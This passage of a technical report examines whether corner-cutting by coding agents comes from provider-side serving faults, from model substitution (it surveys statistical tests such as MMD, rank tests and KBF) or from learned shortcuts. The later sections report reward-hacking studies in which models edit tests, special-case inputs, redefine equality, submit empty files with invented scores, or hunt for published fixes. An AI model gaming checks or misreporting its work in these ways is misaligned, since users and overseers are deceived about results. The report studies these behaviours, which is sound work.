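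Cloudflare, which serves GLM and other open models, guards against cache mix-ups of this kind. According to Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, the server labels each page of cache memory and changes the label when the page passes to another request. If a request is about to read a page whose label doesn't match, the server aborts the request, and the customer gets an error, which is much easier to diagnose than a wrong answer. The check reduced throughput by less than 1%.

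A smaller case involved Amigo AI, which builds its service on other firms' models. In January 2026, about 0.1% of messages in one region came out garbled. According to the company's explanation, recorded by the status-report site Pingoru (2026), a hardware problem had coincided with a change from ASCII to Unicode characters in the prompt that moved the token boundaries. Amigo AI ended the incident by moving the affected prompts to GPT 5.1. The fix didn't confirm the explanation, and the company was still working with its supplier to find the root cause at the time.

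Many status notices give much less detail. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, announced an investigation into "a potential issue" in three parts of its API but gave no symptom or cause. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), posted a month later, concerned requests that failed with errors, not worse answers. Someone who got a careless reply on either day could easily find the notice and assume it explained the reply. A matching date is a reason to run the task again later, but it is not evidence that a server fault caused the careless reply.

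### Busy servers and Anthropic's denial

Anthropic said in its status log that it never "intentionally" lowers model quality at busy times. Its later postmortem omitted that qualifier, saying, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

A bug can make quality depend on load without anyone intending it. The top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch sizes change with the number of people using a server. A change to load balancing made the misrouting much worse. Zhipu's cache conflict showed up only under heavy load. So a user may have correctly noticed that answers got worse at busy hours but misjudged the motive. Anthropic gives no hourly error rates apart from the worst hour of misrouting, so outsiders can't check whether its own faults rose and fell with the working day.

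The postmortem partly supports the denial. It describes three specific mistakes, and none of them looks like a way to save money. The approximate top-k did save time, but Anthropic had used it before the complaints began and stopped using it once the bug was found.

It doesn't prove the denial, though, and Anthropic went further than its evidence when it wrote that the problems users reported "were due to infrastructure bugs alone". Its engineers could read only some of the conversations, and they never reproduced the top-k bug on Sonnet 4. The complaints started in early August, when the only known fault affected 0.8% of the requests to one model. The company can't have traced every complaint to a bug, and some of those users may have run into a weakness of the model itself or gotten poor responses by chance.

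Anthropic was also short of capacity that summer. InfoQ reports that Todd Underwood, the company's head of reliability, apologised on LinkedIn and mentioned "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August". The shortage gives Anthropic a possible motive for secretly reducing quality, but it is not evidence that the company did so.

### Variation without any fault

Even a healthy server can give different answers to the same request at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes this mainly to the server processing requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order in which it adds numbers.

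The order of addition matters because computers round as they go. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A model adds up thousands of products for every token, and the software splits these sums differently for small and large batches. The same batch would give the same result every time, but users can't see who else is sending requests, so the variation looks random to them.

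To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. This software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that otherwise took 26.

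Such differences mostly affect close decisions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the top choice flipping when the two highest scores are nearly equal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several chips, batch sizes and models, and found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved significantly. Unlike the top-k bug, rounding won't normally overturn a 90% choice, though it can swap "read" and "edit" when they are almost tied.

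As with quantization, one different token can change the rest of an agent's session. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the random seed usually can't prevent this on a service that someone else runs.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often reusing a server's cache changes a model's output. It ran 80 tool-use tasks one request at a time, to rule out batching effects, and varied only whether the server reused its cache from earlier requests. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B took a different path from the uncached run in 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. On single-turn mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

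This variation is harmless in the sense that it pushes results in both directions, but it can still mislead anyone who compares single runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test suite moved by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs. A fault, by contrast, lowers the average over many runs. *Same Request, Different Answer* mentions a user report of a possible fault, in which accuracy fell from roughly 78% to 60% when cache reuse interacted with recomputation in the serving program vLLM.

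### From the symptom to a likely fault

Some symptoms narrow the search considerably, and others hardly at all.

| Symptom | Serving fault that fits | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Characters from another language in an ordinary reply | Token corruption; a sampling bug like the one in Codex; mixed-up cache | Text in that language in the files or search results |
| Obvious syntax errors or malformed tool calls | Token corruption | Poor quantization; a reply cut off at the cap |
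| Endless repetition | Damaged or mixed-up cache | Lost reasoning; very low precision |
| One user's whole session is bad while colleagues notice nothing | Sticky misrouting | A fallback to another model; a very long context |
| A strange choice that doesn't recur on a second try | Top-k bug | Normal sampling; variation from batching |
| Unread files, missing tests and a confident final report | None in particular | Effort, prompt, compaction, helper agents, a learned habit |

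A Thai greeting in an English reply is strong evidence of a bug, because a working model almost never produces one. For example, when Codex replies switched to another language, Tibo and the team at OpenAI traced the problem to a fault in their sampling code. A plausible but careless answer is much weaker evidence, since it could also come from a working model or from any of the settings and product faults in the earlier sections.

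However, a serving bug can also make output worse without visibly corrupting it. The misrouted Sonnet 4 requests returned ordinary prose and code, which Anthropic described only as worse. How they were worse is unknown. The postmortem refers to "degraded responses" and counts affected requests, but it has no figures on skipped files, early stops or false claims of success. The three bugs may have produced corner-cutting, and there is an obvious mechanism for the top-k bug, but Anthropic didn't measure it. Anyone who still has Claude Code logs from late August 2025 could compare reads per edit on Sonnet 4 before and after the load-balancing change of 29 August, then look for the same change among users who reached the model through Google.

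## Statistical tests of which model an API serves

If the `model` field and a few repeated tasks don't settle which model answered, an investigator can compare large samples of replies. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a trusted reference gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the API under suspicion. The null hypothesis is that the two behave alike:

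H₀: *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* in the test

The test flags the API if its replies differ from the reference replies by more than chance can plausibly explain. A false alarm is a flag on an API whose replies have the same distribution as the reference. The tester sets the false-alarm rate beforehand, usually at 5% or 1%. The test's power is the probability that it flags an API whose replies have a different distribution.

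Suppose a tester uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 70% power to audit 100 APIs, 10 of which substitute another model. On average, the test will catch 7 of the substitutions, miss 3, and wrongly flag 4.5 honest providers, so about four in ten flags will be false.

### What the tester has to work with

A tester with a model's weights can run it locally and generate as many reference replies as the test needs. For a closed model, the reference replies usually come from the developer's own API, which charges for each one.

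The suspect API always returns text and sometimes returns token probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic returned none. Token probabilities are the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, because a small change in the weights can alter them even when the sampler picks the same token and the text stays the same.

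To use the token probabilities an API returns, the tester computes the probabilities for the same text with the published weights and compares the logarithms token by token. The two sets never match exactly. Cai and colleagues found small differences between two types of Nvidia chip and between two serving programs, and a busy provider's batching may add more. A dishonest provider can also stop returning the probabilities.

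A cooperative provider can offer better proof by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that certifies which code and weights it has loaded. Some Nvidia chips support this, and on a test server with 64 simultaneous requests it reduced throughput by less than 3%. But the customer needs a published fingerprint of the right weights to check the certificate against.

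### Measuring the distance between two samples

Most audits have to rely on text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar replies are within each sample with how similar they are between samples:

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two reference replies to a prompt, *z* and *z*′ are two of the API's replies to it, and E is the average over pairs. The function *k* counts the positions where two replies have the same token.

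For example, suppose the reference replies are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API's replies are "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference replies match in two positions, and so do the two API replies. The four pairs of one reference reply and one API reply have 1, 0, 0 and 1 matches, an average of 0.5. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both samples came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero on average.

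To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, the tester can pool the replies, split them at random into two new groups and recompute the distance, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the original, the tester flags the API.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models with 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, 10 replies per prompt and 50 tokens per reply. The test's median power to detect quantized and watermarked versions was 77.4%. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected a swap between models of different families, but detected a swap from Llama-3.1 70B to Llama-3.1 8B only 75% of the time. After Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 examples of code, the test distinguished its continuations of Wikipedia text from the original model's more than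 half the time.

"Model Equality Testing" reports a summer 2024 audit of 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. It flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. At the test's 1% false-alarm rate, chance would account for about 0.3 flags. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

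This is good evidence that some hosts were serving something different in 2024, but it doesn't show what. Perplexity's replies were less varied than those of the published weights. In the example that Gao and colleagues print, all three Perplexity replies attribute the same book to St. Martin's Press in 1988. A lower sampling temperature than the tester requested could produce such replies from the right weights. Conversely, Together AI had disclosed that it quantized models, yet its endpoints passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper states that he did not share the results with it before publication.)

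### Ranking one reply among many

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test needs several replies to each prompt, and a provider could notice the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the API only once. The test also uses ordinary user prompts, but the tester needs the genuine model's weights to run it.

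For each prompt, the tester generates *m* reference replies locally and gives every reply a score. The score comes from each token's position in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, from most to least probable. The tester takes the logarithm of each position and averages over the reply, so a reply full of unlikely tokens has a high score. The rank of the API's reply to prompt *i* is

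*r*ᵢ = (references with a lower score + *U* × references with the same score) / *m*

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's reply has a higher score than 97 of 100 reference replies and ties with none, its rank is 0.97. One such rank means little. But if the API runs the reference model, the ranks over many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and if it runs something else they may bunch up. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness, with the *n* ranks sorted from smallest to largest:

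ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

An audit with 100 prompts takes 100 API requests and 10,000 local replies. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies from an altered model from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. On user conversations, average power was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three small models, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions. It was at least 0.86 when the weights were right but a hidden system prompt told the model to ignore its safety rules.

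The test can therefore help expose a hidden prompt behind a complaint about corner-cutting, but by itself it can't distinguish a hidden prompt from a swapped model.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

KBF, a relay audit by Fang and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite approach, using facts so obscure that models differ on them, but not so obscure that the official model changes its answer between attempts. One question is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126°C. The test measures agreement with the official API, not accuracy, so a wrong answer works just as well if the official model keeps repeating it.

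The audit has three steps:

1. The tester collects stable answers from the official API. Each subject has its own tolerance, such as 3°C for boiling points.
2. The tester asks the official API again and counts the answers that no longer match. From this count comes *p*₀, a cautious upper limit on how often the genuine model disagrees with itself.
3. The tester puts the same questions to the suspect API and counts the mismatches, *k*, among *n* valid answers. The *p*-value is the probability that a model with mismatch rate *p*₀ would produce at least *k*:

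*p*-value = Pr(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*₀)

Suppose there are 100 questions and the official API contradicts 3 of its own stored answers. The observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. KBF sets *p*₀ at the rate for which 3 or fewer mismatches would have only a 1% probability:

Σⱼ₌₀³ C(100, *j*) *p*₀ʲ (1 − *p*₀)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.01

Here C(100, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* questions out of 100. The solution is about 9.7%, and the suspect API's result then depends on its mismatches:

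| Mismatches out of 100 | *p*-value | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | Pass |
| 15 | 5.9% | Pass |
| 16 | 3.1% | Flag |
| 18 | 0.7% | Flag |

If a cheaper model would mismatch on 40 of the 100 questions, a reseller that always uses it will almost certainly fail the test. A reseller that sends only 20% of requests to the cheaper model, with one question per request, will usually pass. Its expected mismatch rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 40% = 10.4%, so its chance of reaching 16 mismatches is only about 5%. With 500 questions and the same 3% self-disagreement, *p*₀ drops to about 5.3%, and the chance of detecting this reseller rises to about 99%.

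Fang and colleagues tested 16 models with between 105 and 681 questions each. KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price class, and it flagged none of 16 repeat tests of the genuine models. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a model in a higher price class, presumably because the stronger model gave many of the same answers. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tested, cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of creating the questions.

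Seven reseller platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper offer on five of them and the more expensive offer on one. This pattern is consistent with model substitution, but the test can't confirm the cause.

Miao describes an even cheaper audit, at $0.003 to $0.048 for 250 requests. It repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colors, because models have different favorites. Five such questions give five *p*-values, which the audit merges with the Cauchy combination test. With equal weights, the formula is

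*T* = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(0.5 − *p*ⱼ)], combined *p*-value ≈ 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π

One *p*-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 combine to about 0.005, so a single revealing question can be enough.

### Small changes and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues tested several text-only methods against a provider that tries to avoid detection. They trained classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 replies from each version. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing, although earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart.

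Benchmarks were little better at telling the models apart. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Missing such a copy may not matter much to a user with a careless agent, because a well-made 8-bit model performs nearly as well as the original.

Partial substitution is harder to rule out. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an 8-bit model with genuine ones. When the 8-bit replies made up 20% of the mix, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues reported much better results for 8-bit models, and neither paper explains the difference. The power reported for one model and set of prompts may therefore not apply to another.

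A tester also can't avoid statistical tests by setting the temperature to zero and looking for identical text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several hosts of two open models, with the models set to always choose the most probable token. No host's replies ever exactly matched those from the same model run locally.

### Honest hosts also differ

These tests can also detect differences between honest hosts. A host may wrap the user's message in a slightly different template, the markup that separates instructions, questions and answers. It may also have its own default temperature, penalize repeated words, add a system prompt or compute at lower precision.

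A test can flag an API over a trivial difference. When Zhu and colleagues compared a local copy of Mistral-7B with the version served by Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged the served version every time. The API left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the flag rate fell to 21%. The rank test had flagged the same API only 19% of the time.

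Fang and colleagues ran genuine models under six combinations of role prompt, temperature and supplied documents. The MMD test flagged 29 of the 30 cases, and KBF flagged none. The 29 flags are false alarms if the test is used to decide whether a model is genuine, but the MMD test is meant to detect changes in the distribution of replies, and the prompts and settings had changed it.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) widens the null hypothesis so that an API counts as serving the claimed model if its replies fit that model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The method looks for individual replies that remain unusual under all of these configurations, because a change of settings tends to shift all replies a little, while substituting another model on some requests makes a few replies very unusual.

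The tester runs each reply through the claimed model's weights. A token's surprisal, *s*ₜ, is the negative logarithm of its probability at temperature *T*. If *H*ₜ is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point and σₜ² its variance, the score of the whole reply is

*z*(*T*) = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

For example, if a reply has a total surprisal of 150 where the model would average 110 with a standard deviation of 10, its score is 4. The tester doesn't know the host's real temperature, so the method tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the replies' scores closest to zero. It then counts the replies with a score above 3. For each legitimate configuration, the tester simulates honest audits and finds the count that they exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the highest of these counts, and it came to between 5 and 8 replies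 out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 ordinary endpoints that served the claimed model, either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and found a false-alarm rate of at most 0.069 on each. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The other three settings all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the claimed Qwen3.8-27B. In one of them, with long replies from the developer's own platform, power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution.

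The outcome depends heavily on the list of legitimate configurations. When Mei and colleagues removed the five that penalize repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies. But a longer list makes substitutions harder to detect. When they adapted the MMD and rank tests to the same list, neither detected any 10% substitution with 200 requests.

They left one honest host out of the 26 because it openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. These would be false alarms in a check for fraud, but someone wondering why an agent has stopped running tests would want to know about that system prompt.

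A tester has to decide which differences matter before choosing a test. KBF tolerates changes in prompt, temperature and precision, so it is good at identifying models but poor at detecting most of the provider-side causes in the earlier sections. Its questions test recall and need little reasoning, so a host could probably lower the effort setting without affecting the result.

### Comparing hosts of one open model

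Open models allow better comparisons because anyone can run the published weights and several companies often serve the same model. Zhu and colleagues' rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B as behaving differently from their local copy in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged the same model on a different local chip in only 9% of trials, so the type of chip is unlikely to explain the difference.

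Fang and colleagues compared five hosts of GLM-4.7 and four of DeepSeek-V3.2 with a full-precision endpoint for each model. The main KBF test flagged none of the hosts. They then applied McNemar's test, which is more sensitive and uses only the questions where exactly one of the two endpoints matches the stored answer. If the endpoints are equally reliable, each should be the one that matches about half the time. This test distinguished three GLM-4.7 hosts (two running at 4 bits and one at 8) and one DeepSeek host (listed as 8-bit) from the full-precision endpoints.

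Nine comparisons are more likely than one to produce a low *p*-value by chance. Dividing the 5% level by nine gives a stricter limit of 0.0056, which only two of the four differences meet: Venice's GLM-4.7 (*p* = 0.00006) and Novita's DeepSeek (*p* = 0.005). The label alone poorly predicted which hosts differed.

For a coding agent, correct tool calls matter more than the wording of short texts. In 2025, Moonshot AI, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, published a verifier that checks tool calls. It sends the same tool-use requests to Moonshot's own API and to other hosts, then compares when each calls a tool and whether the calls have the required format. A host with the right weights can still do badly if its software parses the model's tool calls incorrectly. An agent using that host may seem to the user to skip steps, so the verifier is more relevant to complaints of corner-cutting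 than a test of Wikipedia continuations is.

### Closed models without an independent reference

A customer who suspects a reseller of serving a different model in place of Claude can compare the reseller's API with Anthropic's. If the customer suspects Anthropic itself, the rank test and API-TAIL are impossible because the customer has no outside copy of the weights, and KBF would compare Anthropic's API with itself.

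Comparing cloud platforms is a partial substitute. Fang and colleagues sent the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five provider routes and got mismatch rates between 5.75% and 6.44%, so KBF flagged none. This agreement makes a fault confined to one platform less likely, but it can't show that the shared model is the one Anthropic evaluated before release, since every platform gets the model from Anthropic.

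Earlier replies from the same API can also serve as the reference. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints after nearly six months, ten still matched their original answers. The exception was GLM-5, whose mismatch rate rose from 4.2% to 16.5%, far too large a change to be due to chance. The cause could be new weights, a new setting or a fault.

Such a comparison needs replies saved while the service was still good, and it would miss any problem present from the start. Testers can also run KBF inside a coding agent, and it raised no false alarms in four set-ups with the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. But Fang and colleagues didn't try swapping the model behind the agent, so it is unknown how often KBF would detect a swap there.

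### From a different model to worse work

An API that the test flags may not be cutting corners, and its answers may not even be worse. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between endpoints with the difference in their scores on a programming benchmark. MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in score differences. Some pairs of endpoints produced very different text but scored equally badly, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

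Passing one of these tests is also weak evidence, because most of them use short answers or replies of 30 to 50 tokens, while an agent may work for hours and skip a check near the end. A provider-side change that mainly affects long sessions, such as lost reasoning or an extra compaction, would leave short replies unchanged.

To connect a flag to corner-cutting, the investigator still has to run the same agent tasks through both APIs and compare counts from the logs, such as reads per edit. If the counts agree, the difference that triggered the flag doesn't explain the complaint, at least on those tasks.

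### Choosing a test

The best choice depends mostly on what the tester can use as a reference.

| Available reference | Method | Cost of one audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, and token probabilities from the API | Compare log-probabilities | Mostly local computing | Few hosts return them; chips and batching add noise |
| Weights, with partial substitution suspected | API-TAIL | Under $0.16 for 200 requests, plus 2–8 minutes on a GPU | Can miss the previous release of the same model |
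| Weights, with a hidden prompt or 4-bit copy suspected | Rank test | 100 requests and 10,000 local replies | Weak against 8-bit copies |
| Official API only | KBF | Up to $0.67, plus the cost of preparing questions | Tolerates most changes of settings |
| Official API and very little money | Miao's short choices | Up to $0.048 for 250 requests | Changed settings can trigger it |
| Saved replies from the same API | MMD | Under $1 at 2024 prices | Detects any change, including harmless ones |

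Fang and colleagues spent a total of $7.07 preparing KBF's questions for six flagship models, and most of the questions remained usable for weeks. KBF is therefore a sensible first test for a suspected reseller. If the results show no difference, the tester can spend the rest of the budget on repeated agent tasks, since further identity tests are unlikely to explain why files went unread.

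## Testing for a learned shortcut once provider-side causes are controlled

An agent can still leave files unread when its API passes every identity test. To find out whether training is responsible, an investigator has to remove the provider-side causes together, measure how much corner-cutting remains, and then restore the causes one at a time.

### A clean baseline

The investigator needs a set of tasks with hidden tests and a written definition of a shortcut. The baseline then takes seven steps:

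1. Request a pinned version of the model.
2. Save the raw request and response for every call, including those of helper agents.
3. Send the effort level explicitly, at high, and confirm it in the saved requests.
4. Replace the product's system prompt with a minimal one.
5. Raise the output cap until no reply ends at it.
6. Start each run in a fresh session that is short enough to avoid compaction.
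7. Repeat everything on a second host, or on local weights at the precision the developer released.

The prompt in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) is a good model for step 4. It lists the agent's tools, gives the locations for finding the task and saving results, and adds nothing about testing or oversight. In step 7, a hosted model and an open release with similar names may have different weights. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) left out the Qwen models because nobody had documented which open release matched which hosted version.

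Runs from different conditions should alternate over the same hours, so that a server fault or an unannounced update affects every condition. The investigator can repeat calls that fail with a server error, but should log each failure. Whoever grades the runs shouldn't know which condition each run came from.

A language model is a poor choice as the only grader. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had two Claude models look for cheating in transcripts that all contained it. The graders caught 86 to 89% of cases in small programming problems but only 42 to 65% in larger projects. In one case that a grader missed, Opus 4.1 had cited "backward compatibility" to defend code that contradicted the specification.

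### From 24% to 9%

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investigator makes 200 runs through the product and 200 through the bare API under the baseline conditions. The agent takes a shortcut in 48 of the product runs (24%) and 18 of the API runs (9%). The 95% interval for the difference is

0.24 − 0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.07

or about 8 to 22 percentage points. Something in the product therefore raises the rate, at least on these tasks. The formula treats the runs as independent, so if they consist of 20 tasks repeated ten times each, the result is less certain to hold for other tasks.

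The next step is to add single layers to the bare API and remove single layers from the product. These numbers are invented too:

| Condition (200 runs each) | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Bare API, high effort, minimal prompt | 9% |
| Bare API with medium effort | 12% |
| Bare API with the product's system prompt | 11% |
| Bare API with the product's tools and history | 10% |
| Product as shipped | 24% |
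| Product with high effort | 13% |
| Product with the minimal prompt | 14% |

An investigator who ran only the first four conditions would see increases of 3, 2 and 1 points, each too small to distinguish from chance with 200 runs. Together they account for only 6 of the 15 points. But in the product, raising the effort lowers the rate by 11 points, and replacing the prompt lowers it by 10. So medium effort and the product's prompt probably raise the rate mostly when combined. A run on the bare API with both would test this.

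In a mixed case like this, there is no good way to say whether the effort setting or the prompt caused the 15 points, because removing either one eliminates most of them. The 24% also doesn't split neatly into 9 points from the model and 15 from the provider, because the 15 points depend partly on how these weights respond to the settings.

### What the remaining 9% could be

The 9% may come from learned shortcutting, but provider-side causes could still explain it. Users of a closed API can't see the numerical precision, the servers, any instructions the provider adds, or any safeguards that act without notice, such as the one Anthropic briefly planned for Fable 5. A similar rate on a second cloud platform wouldn't rule these causes out, because both platforms could share a software layer that users can't see.

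Some of the 18 runs may not be shortcuts. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, about four of the 18 are false positives. Others may come from tasks with ambiguous instructions, or from steps that the model can't do. To check for inability, the investigator can give the agent just the step it skipped. If the agent runs the integration tests properly when asked to do nothing else, it was able to run them.

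When the weights are published, the investigator can run the model locally at its released precision, with known software and no hidden prompt. If 9% of runs still contain a genuine shortcut, those runs meet this report's definition of learned shortcutting. With a closed model, an outsider has to rely on positive evidence that training produced the behaviour.

### Tests that honest work can't pass

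One such sign is that the agent does what a grader checks for instead of what the task requires. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how the work is graded.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini took existing coding tasks and changed the unit tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification describes a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test passes only if the function rejects 7. They told the agents to follow the specification, so an honest agent fails the test. An agent can pass by adding a special case for 7, so the pass rate directly measures cheating.

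The "one-off" version of the tasks changed a single expected result, and the "conflicting" version added a second test that contradicted the first. On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 smaller programming problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Some agents edited the tests, although they had been told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that any comparison succeeded.

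Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the prompt mattered. On the smaller problems in their conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt. A stricter prompt, which told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, reduced this to 1%. Under the same strict prompt, o3, another OpenAI model, cheated 33% of the time. The prompt made less difference on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under a loose prompt and 54% under a strict one. Giving the agent a way to abandon the task and call for a human lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

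The prompt affected how often GPT-5 cheated, but the tendency to cheat most likely came from training. The loose prompts asked for a working function and forbade changes to the tests. They did not hint at special cases or redefined comparisons, so the model must have already known those methods. The models also cheated in different ways on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

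Zhong and colleagues controlled several provider-side causes by writing their own harnesses, setting reasoning to medium effort or 4,096 tokens, and varying the prompt, the tools and access to the tests. But they didn't test whether high effort changes the cheating rate, and they don't name the hosts or the numerical precision in their description of the setup. Poor quantization could make a model fail more often, but it is unlikely to explain code that counts calls in order to pass one particular test.

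A gap between visible and hidden test scores is weaker evidence of a learned shortcut. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests of individual features and kept back tests that combined them. Every leading agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, and smaller models had larger gaps. The paper uses the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but combining features is also harder than building each one. A weak model would show a gap even without taking shortcuts, and a gap might also appear if a reseller had swapped a strong model for a smaller one.

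### Different models in one harness

If several models do the same tasks with the same prompt and tools, differences between them are more likely to come from the weights. Gui ran nine models on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, three times each. The agents could read the project but not change it. Gui blocked the network and removed every later version of the code, so the agents could not find a published fix.

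Most of the models looked for an existing fix anyway, searching the project's history, then its internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk. On one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be among the stored files. When every search failed, it began writing a plan. On another task, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it, then worked out its own.

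MiniMax-M3.1-Flash searched for answers on nine of the ten tasks from two of the projects. Kimi K2.7 did nothing suspicious on nine of the ten, and on the other it only queried installed packages, a normal step when fixing a build failure. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing suspicious on any of the full set of 20 tasks. Gui concludes that the searching is a shortcut learned in training environments where the answer was available.

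That is plausible, since the habit persisted where it could bring no benefit. But Gui goes too far in attributing every difference between the models to training. The setup does not specify effort levels, and a different host may have served each model. Some of the searches Gui counts, such as listing the system's header files, can be ordinary engineering. An agent that looks for a published fix, fails to find one, and then does the work has not cut corners as defined here, provided its report is honest.

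Thaman's benchmark is closer to the usual complaint. Its tasks can be solved honestly but also offer shortcuts. In one, the agent must train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with plausible, invented scores.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison for R1-Zero because both started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0 to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher on all four types of task.

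Thaman gave all the models the same prompt, tools and time limit, but the description of the experiments omits the hosts and the precision. To explain the gap between the siblings R1-Zero and V3, a serving fault would have had to affect R1-Zero on every type of task but not V3, which is possible but unlikely. The small rates call for some caution, because Thaman gives V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8% for individual task types, yet a single exploit in ten instances of six steps each would be 1.7%. The large gap between the siblings is much more convincing than differences of a few tenths of a point. As Thaman acknowledges, the siblings' training also differed in more than reinforcement learning.

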